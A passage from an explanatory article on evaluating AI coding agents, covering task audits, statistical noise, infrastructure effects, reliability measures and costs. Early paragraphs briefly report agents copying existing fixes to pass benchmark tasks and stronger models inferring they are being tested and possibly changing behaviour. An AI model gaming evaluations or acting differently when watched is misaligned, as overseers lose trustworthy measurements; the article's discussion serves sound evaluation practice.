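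Cursor has a reason to publicize this, since it promotes its private CursorBench as the better kind of test. But its own model had the largest drop on Pro, which makes the study more credible. The numbers are only a limited guide to other evaluations, because Cursor used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history, and the agents looked for answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

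Whether retrieving an existing answer counts as cheating depends on what the evaluation is for. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should normally use the fix, and users would want an agent to do the same. Retrieval becomes a problem when evaluators report the score as a measure of how well the agent solves new bugs. To measure that, they can remove later commits from the repository, allow only the network access the task needs, and search the transcripts for copied answers. If open access is part of the task, evaluators should say so next to the score.

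Jain also reports that stronger models sometimes infer that they are being tested, which may change their behaviour in ways that no network restriction prevents. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the installed copy of the program was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

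### An audit procedure

The team with 100 tasks can check its own evaluation in a few days, starting with the reference solutions. It should run each one several times, and not just when the task is new, in the environment the agents will use and with the same network restrictions. A solution that passes four times out of five has an unstable test. One that worked last year and now fails may depend on a file that has since disappeared, like the dataset in CORE-Bench.

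The team next checks the tasks that no agent solves. Someone reads the best attempt at each and asks whether a reasonable colleague would have accepted it. If so, the team can confirm the fault as the SWE-Gym researchers did, by running the tests on a valid alternative solution. Those researchers usually repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to its description, without revealing the solution, and left the tests unchanged. This is quick, but it makes the request more detailed than a user's would be. If users wouldn't care about the requirement, changing the test is better.

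The team also has to read transcripts of passes, which is easy to skip because nothing seems to be wrong. Suppose the agent passed 60 tasks and failed 40, but its work was correct in eight of the failures and incomplete or copied in six of the passes. If the team reads only the failures, it will correct the score from 60% to 68%, when reading both would give 62%. Auditing only the failures can only raise a score, so it is especially tempting before a launch.

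Larger evaluations produce too many transcripts to read in full. METR runs every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes a score. A small team could do the same and also review a random sample of passing runs that weren't flagged, to get some idea of what the flags miss.

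Finally, the team records what changed in each revision, when and why, and which version produced each score. It should regrade all the agents it still compares, including those whose results nobody questioned, or rerun them if the change affects the attempt and not just the grading. METR keeps a dated public list of updates to its estimates, including its March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake.

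Ganhotra wants the same from public benchmarks and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would list what reviewers found, which unstated details the tests require and what the maintainers did about leaks. It would also include a second score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks as well. OpenAI's audits fall short of it because the company published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Other developers can't exclude the tasks OpenAI considers broken and recalculate their scores.

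## Telling a real improvement from noise

Even when every task is sound and no answers have leaked, an evaluation rarely gives the same score twice. Suppose the old version of the team's agent solved 60 of 100 tasks and the new version solves 65. Before adopting the new version, the team needs to know how often a five-task gain would appear without any real improvement.

### Three sources of variation

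A score depends partly on which tasks the team happened to choose. The team's 100 tasks stand in for everything users might ask, and a different 100 might have been easier. The same agent can also solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Machine failures affect the score too, since a container that runs out of memory ends the trial whatever the agent was doing.

Adding tasks makes the result depend less on any one task, and running more trials per task averages out random variation between trials. Neither corrects for an underpowered machine, which can make the same tasks fail every time.

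### The margin of error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection. The measured pass rate then differs from the rate on the whole collection by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a pass rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60 successes in 100 tasks, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the pass rate, from about 50% to 70%. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks. With one trial per task, the formula accounts for variation from the choice of tasks and from randomness within each trial, but not for machine faults.

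The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten tasks about the same feature provide less information than ten unrelated ones, because an agent that misunderstands the feature may fail them all. Miller gives a correction for such clusters. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

A team that builds its tasks from user complaints also breaks the assumption of a random draw, because it has deliberately collected failures, and no formula corrects for that. The interval then describes how the agent would do on similar complaints, which may be quite different from how it does in ordinary use.

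### Comparing two versions

The team cares more about the difference between the two scores than about either score. If each version had run on a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error of that difference would be 6.8 points, more than the five-point gain.

To work out how many tasks a comparison needs, evaluators usually set two requirements. The test should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (the significance level), and it should detect a real gain of a chosen size 80% of the time (the power). With one trial per task, Miller's formula for the number of tasks becomes

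n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

where d is the gain and v is the variance of the difference between the versions on a single task. For pass rates of 60% and 65% on separate sets of tasks, v is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4675. Detecting the five-point gain therefore takes about 1,500 tasks for each version.

Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison much more precise, because a hard task counts against both. Suppose the new version alone solves 12.5% of the tasks and the old one alone solves 7.5%, so they disagree on 20%. Then v is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and about 620 tasks are enough. With its 100 tasks, the team could reliably detect a gain of about 12 points or more, compared with 18 points on separate sets.

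A disagreement rate of 20% is realistic, if slightly optimistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that v is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 60%, two models would disagree on about 24% of tasks, which raises the number of tasks needed from 620 to about 750.

Suppose that in the team's actual result, the new version solved 13 tasks that the old one missed and missed 8 that the old one solved. McNemar's test leaves out the 79 tasks on which the two versions agreed and compares the 13-to-8 split with tosses of a fair coin. Twenty-one tosses would give a split at least that uneven 38% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 14.

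That would be too weak to publish, but the team may still be right to adopt the new version. If the two versions cost the same and nothing else separates them, it makes sense to choose the one with the higher score. With 100 shared tasks, this rule picks the better version about 87% of the time when the true difference is five points, but only about 59% of the time when it is one point. The earlier example of ten possible changes assumed an evaluation that judged one-point changes correctly 80% of the time. Reaching that accuracy would take about 1,400 tasks, so most product teams can't tell small improvements from small mistakes one by one.

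The small starting sets that Anthropic recommends are even less sensitive. With 30 tasks, if two versions get different results on 30% of them, a team can reliably detect only gains of about 25 percentage points or more.

The more changes a team tests, the more likely it is to mistake noise for an improvement. If it tests ten useless changes with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement is roughly one in five. Retesting the apparent improvement, preferably on held-out tasks, catches most of these mistakes.

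### How much an unchanged agent varies

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured chance within trials by running the same agents repeatedly. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two sampling settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 transcripts. For a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

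A developer who reports a two-point improvement from one run of each version may therefore be reporting luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine full runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. These figures cover only chance variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show whether the better agent would also score higher on other tasks.

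Scores vary more on small evaluations. On 100 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would grow from 1.5 points to about 3.4, and the difference between two runs of an unchanged agent would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The team's five-point gain would then be within the normal variation between runs.

The variation starts early in a trial. In one case, the model Qwen3-32B had to change a class called `Paginator` in Django, a web framework. Two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens, then one began to search for the class while the other began to check Django's source code. The first run guessed which file to search and later inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

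Both runs used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. The scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 also cut the pass rate in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being measured.

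An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks change a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of an early coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks. The scores stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. For the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two runs of the same agent have different results on about 22% of tasks. So when a new version's results differ from the old version's on 20% of tasks, the change to the agent may have caused little or none of that difference.

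Stronger models than these existed even at the time, and agents that solve nearly every task have less room to vary. The researchers expect longer tasks to increase the variation because early differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this.

### What repeated trials can and cannot reduce

Running each task several times reduces only the chance within trials. If a team runs each of n tasks K times and averages the results for each task, the variance of its score is

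(variance between tasks + average variance within a task/K)/n

Miller considers a case where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks, from 0 to 100%. Two trials per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials cuts it by more than two-thirds. For 100 such tasks, the standard error falls from 5.0 percentage points with one trial to 3.5 with four, and more trials can't bring it below 2.9. Running 400 different tasks once each would lower it to 2.5, but that would require writing 300 more tasks.

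If the team runs four trials on each of 100 tasks, it should average the trials for each task first and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Treating the trials as 400 independent results would make the margin of error look smaller than it is.

Repeated trials help more when a team compares two similar versions, because mostly the same tasks are hard for both. Wang found that random variation between trials of the same task is then usually the larger part of the noise. In one example, two training runs that started from the same model were tested on SWE-bench Verified. Compared task by task, their results differed by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five successive versions from each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

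Repeated trials help most when a change has a similar effect on every task. If a new tool raised the agent's chance of success by five points on every task, about seven trials of each version on each of the team's 100 tasks would be enough to detect it. But a tool might help with long files and hurt with short ones. If its true effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the team could not reliably detect an average gain of 5.5 points or less, however many trials it ran on those tasks.

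Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for calculating confidence intervals only from the variation between runs, which leaves out the choice of tasks. Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. A regression suite contains the behaviour a team wants to preserve, so only variation between runs matters. Leaderboard readers usually want to know which agent is better at this kind of work in general, and the published intervals are too narrow for that.

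### When the machine affects the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were also failing because of errors in Anthropic's container system. Terminal-Bench recommended an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so it killed any container whose memory use exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's provider let containers go over briefly.

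Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
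| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would leave more than two points of the increase unexplained. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

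In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science, which under a tight memory limit exhausts the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. A tight limit favours the second approach, while a generous one lets both succeed. Either limit is a reasonable test, but the two can rank the same models differently.

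The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points, across 227 tasks with ten trials each. Anthropic also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but it didn't measure this.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of resources and setting a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that the score is about the same at either. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method to reset its limits and now gives every task eight hours. Frontier models rarely ran out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

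Until evaluators document and match their settings, Anthropic says, leaderboard differences below three points "deserve skepticism". Larger differences can deserve it too on a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, where the choice of tasks alone can easily produce a gap of more than three points. A team comparing versions of its own agent has an easier job because it can alternate trials of the old and new versions on the same machines, so that a temporary slowdown affects both.

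### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A good average pass rate is little help to a user whose agent fixes one bug and then fails at a similar one. Two measures describe this inconsistency better than the pass rate does. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

If an agent has a 75% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or 42%. Pass@k suits a product that can make several attempts and recognise a good one, which in practice requires tests or a reviewer. If users run the product once and expect it to work every time, pass^k is the better measure.

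The same 75% pass rate means something different when it is an average over many tasks. An agent that always solves 75 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 25 has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 75%. Real agents fall between this extreme and having the same chance on every task. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, the model Devstral 2 had a pass rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. With a 63.5% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 99% and its pass^5 would have been 10%. Its result was therefore predictable on most tasks and varied by chance on roughly a quarter of them.

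To estimate pass^k for a task, an evaluator runs at least k trials and calculates the fraction of possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. If three of four trials succeed, only one of the four groups of three contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate gives 42%, but this shortcut overstates reliability on average. The suite's score is the mean of the estimates for all tasks.

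The attempts counted in pass@k have to be separate trials. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Pass@k* against counting the unit tests in a single trial as attempts. A submission that passes four of its ten tests would then get a pass@5 of 98%, although the agent tried once and failed. Most of their data is synthetic, so it is poor evidence of how common the mistake is.

Other work from 2026 shows how much inconsistency an average score can hide. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores typically fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 (at least one of three runs passes) and pass^3 (all three pass). In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 19.3% of individual runs passed, but only 13.8% of tasks passed in all five runs. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time.

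*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* also found that reliability differs between models. On the same 50 tasks, results varied between runs for 18% of tasks with one GPT model and 46% with Claude Sonnet. But in an independent set of Sonnet runs, on the 87 tasks that the 50 came from, results varied for only 25%. Measures of reliability are noisy themselves, so a comparison based on one set of runs can be misleading.

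*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary software, uses McNemar's test to compare reliability. It counts a task as solved only if every run succeeds, then compares the number of tasks that became reliable with the number that stopped being reliable. A coding team could use the same test on its regression suite. A task that drops from five successes in five runs to three is an early warning that the pass rate might not show.

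*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the consistency of an agent's results from the consistency of its steps and of its costs. An agent that always fixes the bug can still be hard to budget for if one fix costs ten times as much as another.

### Running only part of a benchmark

Since every extra trial costs money, evaluators are tempted to run only a fraction of the tasks. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) tested when this is safe by replaying published results for pairs of agents. He revealed them a few tasks at a time, in random order, and checked whether the partial results led to the same choice as the full benchmark.

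He counted a fraction of the tasks as sufficient if it led to the wrong answer at most 5% of the time, left at most 25% of comparisons undecided, and included tasks from every group, such as each software project, roughly in proportion to the group's size. The table shows the smallest sufficient fraction for finding out which agent scored higher and for finding out whether one won by more than ten points.

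| Benchmark | Which agent scored higher | Whether one won by more than ten points |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% | 35% |

The requirement to cover every project probably explains more of the difference between AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. Closer scores don't explain it, since about 70% of the pairs differed by more than ten points on both benchmarks. With a quarter of the tasks, Huang's method left 94% of comparisons on SWE-bench Verified undecided, and random samples often contain too few tasks from some project. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the benchmark was enough when only one task from each project was required. An evaluator who samples from each project in proportion may therefore need fewer tasks than the table suggests.

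Choosing the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On τ-bench, a quarter of the tasks chosen this way cost only 11.5% as much as running them all, but they never covered the required groups and led to wrong choices.

Huang treats the score on the finished benchmark as the truth, although it is a noisy measurement too. A half-point difference on 500 tasks may be luck, so matching it may only reproduce that luck. His results are most useful for screening. The team with 100 tasks could run 30 of them, spread across its projects, to discard a version that is clearly worse, and run the full set only when the decision is close.

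### What a published score should disclose

A reader who sees only "65%" can't tell how much the score would change on another day or in another laboratory. Much of the missing information is about the setup. Epoch AI found that the same open model scored differently depending on which company served it, partly because some providers returned errors or cut answers short. In one case OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers, didn't pass Amazon Bedrock the correct setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels Epoch AI tested. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure problems, which could skew their scores if the missing tasks were unusually hard or easy.

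Evaluators should also report the computing budget with the score, because evaluations with fixed budgets can understate what models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this when it ran frontier models with large computing budgets on several kinds of task, including software engineering.

A useful report would include:

- the model, its provider and settings, and the harness with its version
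- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks and any that the evaluator left out, with the selection rule if it ran only a part
- the number of trials per task, and a margin of error that states whether it covers the choice of tasks or only the variation between runs
- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, the time limit, and the limit on tokens or money
- the number of trials that ended in infrastructure errors, and whether the evaluator repeated them or counted them as failures
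- the result of every trial on every task

The last item, results for each task, lets outsiders do the most: they can compare two agents on the same tasks, calculate pass^k or exclude a task that turns out to be broken. Maintainers of private benchmarks can publish these results under anonymous task numbers without revealing the tasks.

When a team compares two versions of an agent, the difference between their scores, with its interval, is more informative than two separate scores. The team could write, "On the same 100 tasks, with one trial each, the new version solved five more than the old one (95% interval: four fewer to 14 more)."

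## What evaluation costs in money, time and labour

More tasks, repeated trials and regular audits make an evaluation more reliable, but each takes money or somebody's time. An evaluator pays to build the tasks, run the agents, grade the results and keep the tasks up to date. Building the tasks tends to be the largest expense at first, but running the agents overtakes it once a team tests often.

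### Building the tasks

Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent 40 hours or more per task on FrontierCode. Its 150 tasks therefore took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, that labour would cost at least $600,000, not including Cognition's own reviewers.

A product team can build evaluation tasks from its own bug tracker for far less, because it already knows the code. If each of 100 tasks took four hours to write, test and review, the set would take one developer 400 hours, or ten weeks, and cost $40,000 at the same rate.

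Some evaluators also pay people to attempt the tasks so they can compare agents with humans. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, participants in a test of unfamiliar games received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. This kind of comparison would cost much more for coding tasks that take a skilled person several days.

### Running the agents

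The most detailed public accounting is for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, published in April 2026, its 21,730 runs cost $40,000, or $1.84 per run, and running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost roughly $320,000.

Running an agent on 50 SWE-bench issues cost between $4 and $1,600. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, attributes the range to model prices and harness design. The cheapest runs used DeepSeek R1, at 8 cents per issue, and the most expensive used Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort, at $32. The median was $3.26 per issue.

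Long trials are especially expensive because the harness resends the growing history at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, a 40-step trial sends about four times as much as a 20-step trial. Providers charge less for repeated text that they have stored, but this only partly offsets the increase. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agentic coding tasks use about 1,000 times as many tokens as coding questions in a chat. In an older letter, *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Andrew Ng estimated that testing 20 ideas on 1,000 examples each would cost $200, or one cent per example. At $3 per trial, the same 20,000 tests would cost $60,000.

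Newer figures for short coding tasks are close to the leaderboard's average. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs of $715 to $935, depending on the model, for one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or less than $2 per task. Gaba and colleagues at Databricks report costs of $1.28, $1.94 and $2.09 per task for three models.

According to The Decoder, a full run of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 4.8. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's games cost between $17,332 and $49,791. The most expensive run used no reasoning effort. In the same setup, the highest effort cost $26,098 and scored much better, so lowering the effort doesn't always save money.

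### A monthly budget for the team with 100 tasks

Cursor publishes the average cost per task on CursorBench 4.1 for each model and effort setting, based on token use and list prices. The table assumes that the team's own tasks cost about the same. Running each of its 100 tasks five times, to average out chance, takes 500 trials per version. The last column shows the monthly cost of testing 20 versions, or about one per working day.

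| Model and effort | CursorBench score | Cost per task | One version | 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 37.5% | $0.31 | $155 | $3,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 33.2% | $3.00 | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 | $1,535 | $30,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 58.8% | $17.84 | $8,920 | $178,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 61.3% | $48.11 | $24,055 | $481,100 |

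At about $3 per trial, the team's spending on running the agent would exceed what it spent on writing the tasks within two months, or within a week at about $18 per trial.

Gemini 4 Neon scores only one point lower than Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort and costs about a sixth as much. But the team can't test with the cheaper model, because the results have to apply to the model its users get. These sums also leave out the cost of containers, model judges and trials that the team has to repeat after a machine failure.

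### Grading and upkeep

Using a model as the judge can add a lot to the cost of an evaluation. PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, scores their work against 8,316 criteria. Running the agent costs about $8,000. Grading with a small model adds $1,320, while grading with the larger o1 model would add about $16,600, twice the cost of running the agent. OpenAI also made a version that halves the cost of the agent runs and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but it doesn't run the agents' code, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

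Reading transcripts takes labour for as long as the evaluation is in use. If a developer reads 30 transcripts for each version, at ten minutes per transcript, 20 versions a month take 100 hours, more than half of a full-time job.

Maintaining a benchmark includes replacing tasks, as Cursor has repeatedly done, and rerunning agents on the new ones. Running one new CursorBench task once with all 53 combinations of model and effort on the current leaderboard would cost about $280, so replacing 100 tasks would cost about $28,000 in model use alone. Harder tasks also make every later run more expensive. Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* gives $5.69 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on version 3.2, and the same model costs $7.60 on version 4.1. Part of that increase may come from a change in which charges Cursor counts.

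### Waiting for the slowest trial

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* compares three setups in which agents averaged between 6.7 and 17.7 minutes per task in mid-2026. At ten minutes each, 500 trials would take 83 hours if run one after another. Trials don't depend on each other, so a team can run them at the same time. Epoch AI describes a team that used 32 machines to cut a run of 300 SWE-bench tasks from several days to several hours.

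If every trial has its own machine, the run takes as long as its slowest trial, which can be far longer than the average. A talk published by AI Engineer reports an average of 31 million tokens per trial on one benchmark and 877 million for the longest, about 28 times as many. If time grew in proportion to tokens and the average trial took ten minutes, the longest would take nearly five hours. Adding trials makes a long one more likely. If 1% of trials take more than four hours, a run of 100 trials has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a run of 500 has a 99% chance.

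Some benchmarks use long tasks by design. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes one with 34 tasks that each allow the agent up to 20 hours, with five trials per task. Even if all the trials run at once, an evaluator may have to wait most of a day for the result.

This delay can matter more than the bill, because developers often choose the next change after seeing what the last one did. They can go through several rounds in a day if results arrive in half an hour, but only one if results take 20 hours, however much money they have. They can test unrelated ideas in parallel, but an idea that depends on the previous result has to wait for it.

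The last 5% of trials to finish are probably among the hardest, so stopping before they finish would inflate the score. A safer method is to set the same time limit for both versions in advance and count any trial that exceeds it as a failure. This favours faster agents, which is reasonable if users also care about speed.

### Why agent evaluations are hard to shrink

Fixed sets of questions are far easier to shrink than agent evaluations. One group cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 with little effect on the ranking. Another reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions give the same information about which model is better.

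For agent evaluations, the EvalEval article puts the best reduction at only 2 to 3.5 times. Agent benchmarks are already small, and cutting the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by a factor of 200 would leave two or three. The tasks also overlap less. Across eight benchmarks, Ndzomga found average correlations of only 0.03 to 0.30 between agents' results on one task and on another, so one task is a poor substitute for the rest. The harness can also change which tasks an agent solves, so a subset that worked well for one harness may be misleading for another. Each remaining task also still needs a long run.

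In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and found larger savings for ranking models across many kinds of work. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and could cut costs by up to 83%. They also estimated that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of a single benchmark's ranking by less than 0.1, because each benchmark had results from only a few harnesses. Someone comparing models would therefore gain more by paying for another harness than for more tasks. These findings don't help a team measure how well its own agent works on its own code.

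### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to save money is to start with the 30-task screen described earlier, which costs $90 per version at $3 per trial. Suppose the team gives the full test only to versions that do at least as well on the screen as the current one. If most of the 20 versions have almost no effect, the screen removes about eight of them, and the monthly bill falls from $30,000 to about $19,800. But if a new version and the current one get different results on 20% of tasks, the screen would also discard about one in five of the versions that are really five points better.

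The team could make the screen more lenient by discarding only versions that fall at least three tasks behind. It would then reject only about one in twenty of those improvements, but also only 15% of the versions that have no effect. A version ten points worse would still pass about 40% of the time. A small screen is therefore mainly useful for catching changes that badly damage the agent.

Another kind of screen uses a cheap model. Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort costs about a sixtieth as much per task as Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort, and it is good enough to show whether a new tool crashes. It is a weaker test of whether the tool helps, because the stronger model may not have the problem that the tool solves.

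Ndzomga suggests running only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, because tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails don't help rank the agents. This rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. With the median cut of 58%, the team would run 42 tasks and pay $630 per version instead of $1,500.

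The team would no longer be able to measure the overall pass rate, because the remaining tasks aren't typical. It would also lose the easy tasks it needs to catch regressions. Ndzomga recommends at least five to ten full runs before choosing the tasks, and about 15 for a stable selection. The selection also becomes outdated as agents improve. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the rule left only four of 65 tasks.

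Stopping trials early saves money. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing it. Their program, EarlyEval, learns from earlier agents' transcripts to recognise when success or failure is nearly certain, then stops the trial and records the predicted result. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of trials, and its predictions were correct for about 95% of those. It saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens; the token saving was larger because the last steps include the longest history. Agents' measured pass rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. A looser setting saved 63% of the steps but changed the pass rates by 4.1 points.

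Even a one-point error is a problem for a team trying to detect small improvements. The errors may also be biased. In one Terminal-Bench test, early stopping lowered the scores of the three leading agents by between 1.2 and 4.6 points, perhaps because the program was trained mostly on weaker agents, which fail when they struggle for a long time. The program also predicted success less reliably for a harness that wasn't in its training data. The team would collect 10,000 transcripts in a month of testing, which should be enough to train its own predictor, but a change to the agent could alter the signs the predictor relies on.

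Both methods ranked agents of very different ability in almost the same order as the full test did. Two versions of one agent are much harder to tell apart, and neither study shows that a shortened test can distinguish them.

A fixed cap is a cruder way to end trials early. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark for changes that span several repositories, stops every run at $10 or 300 steps. This makes the maximum cost easy to calculate, but some runs that would have succeeded under a higher cap are counted as failures.

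Sharing results avoids paying for the same run twice. A lab, a university and an auditor may all test the same model on the same benchmark, which is why EvalEval promotes its shared format. According to the article, using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks. Shared results can help the team choose which models to try, but the team still has to test its own agent, and the results may come from a different harness or an older version of the model.

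### Who can't afford to evaluate

Most of these sums are small for a large lab. Eight repeats of the leaderboard would cost less than 1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Even testing at $180,000 a month comes to about $2.2 million a year. Waiting time limits such a lab more than the price of running the tests.

Academics have much smaller budgets. *Spine* (2026), which presents a method for managing what a coding agent remembers, ran only 50 of the 200 tasks in one benchmark because of the cost. Testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000. Much smaller sums can also affect what researchers test. The leaderboard of *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers construction finance, includes only open-weight models, which cost $0.78 to $2.98 each to run. *CFAgentBench* estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 would cost $35 to $57 each time the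 leaderboard was updated.

Outside evaluators who test new models for dangerous abilities can't wait for prices to fall. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. The same test may soon be cheap, but by then many people can afford the ability it was meant to detect early. Cottier thought that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

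More money would solve only some of outside testers' problems. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection with a usage limit, so they can't run large evaluations in time even if they can pay for them. Companies also give them access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that developers published about their models. The developers did 68% of the evaluations internally and also funded some of the outside evaluators.

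For a small company, $30,000 a month is roughly the cost of two more developers at $100 an hour. The company can still run a useful evaluation for much less if its tasks are short. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, tested eight models three times each on 21 small tasks for $491 in total. But small tasks become too easy sooner. In a later round, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first place, each succeeding in 58 of 63 runs. Fable 5.1 cost $75 and Opus 5 cost $120, which is enough of a difference for a small team to choose between them.

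## Turning results into a better agent

A team can often choose between two finished models by comparing their scores and prices. To improve its own agent, the team also has to find out why the agent failed and whether fixing one failure causes others. Developers usually work in a loop. They run the evaluation, study the failures, change the agent and run the evaluation again. Then they release the new version to some users and turn the complaints into new evaluation tasks.

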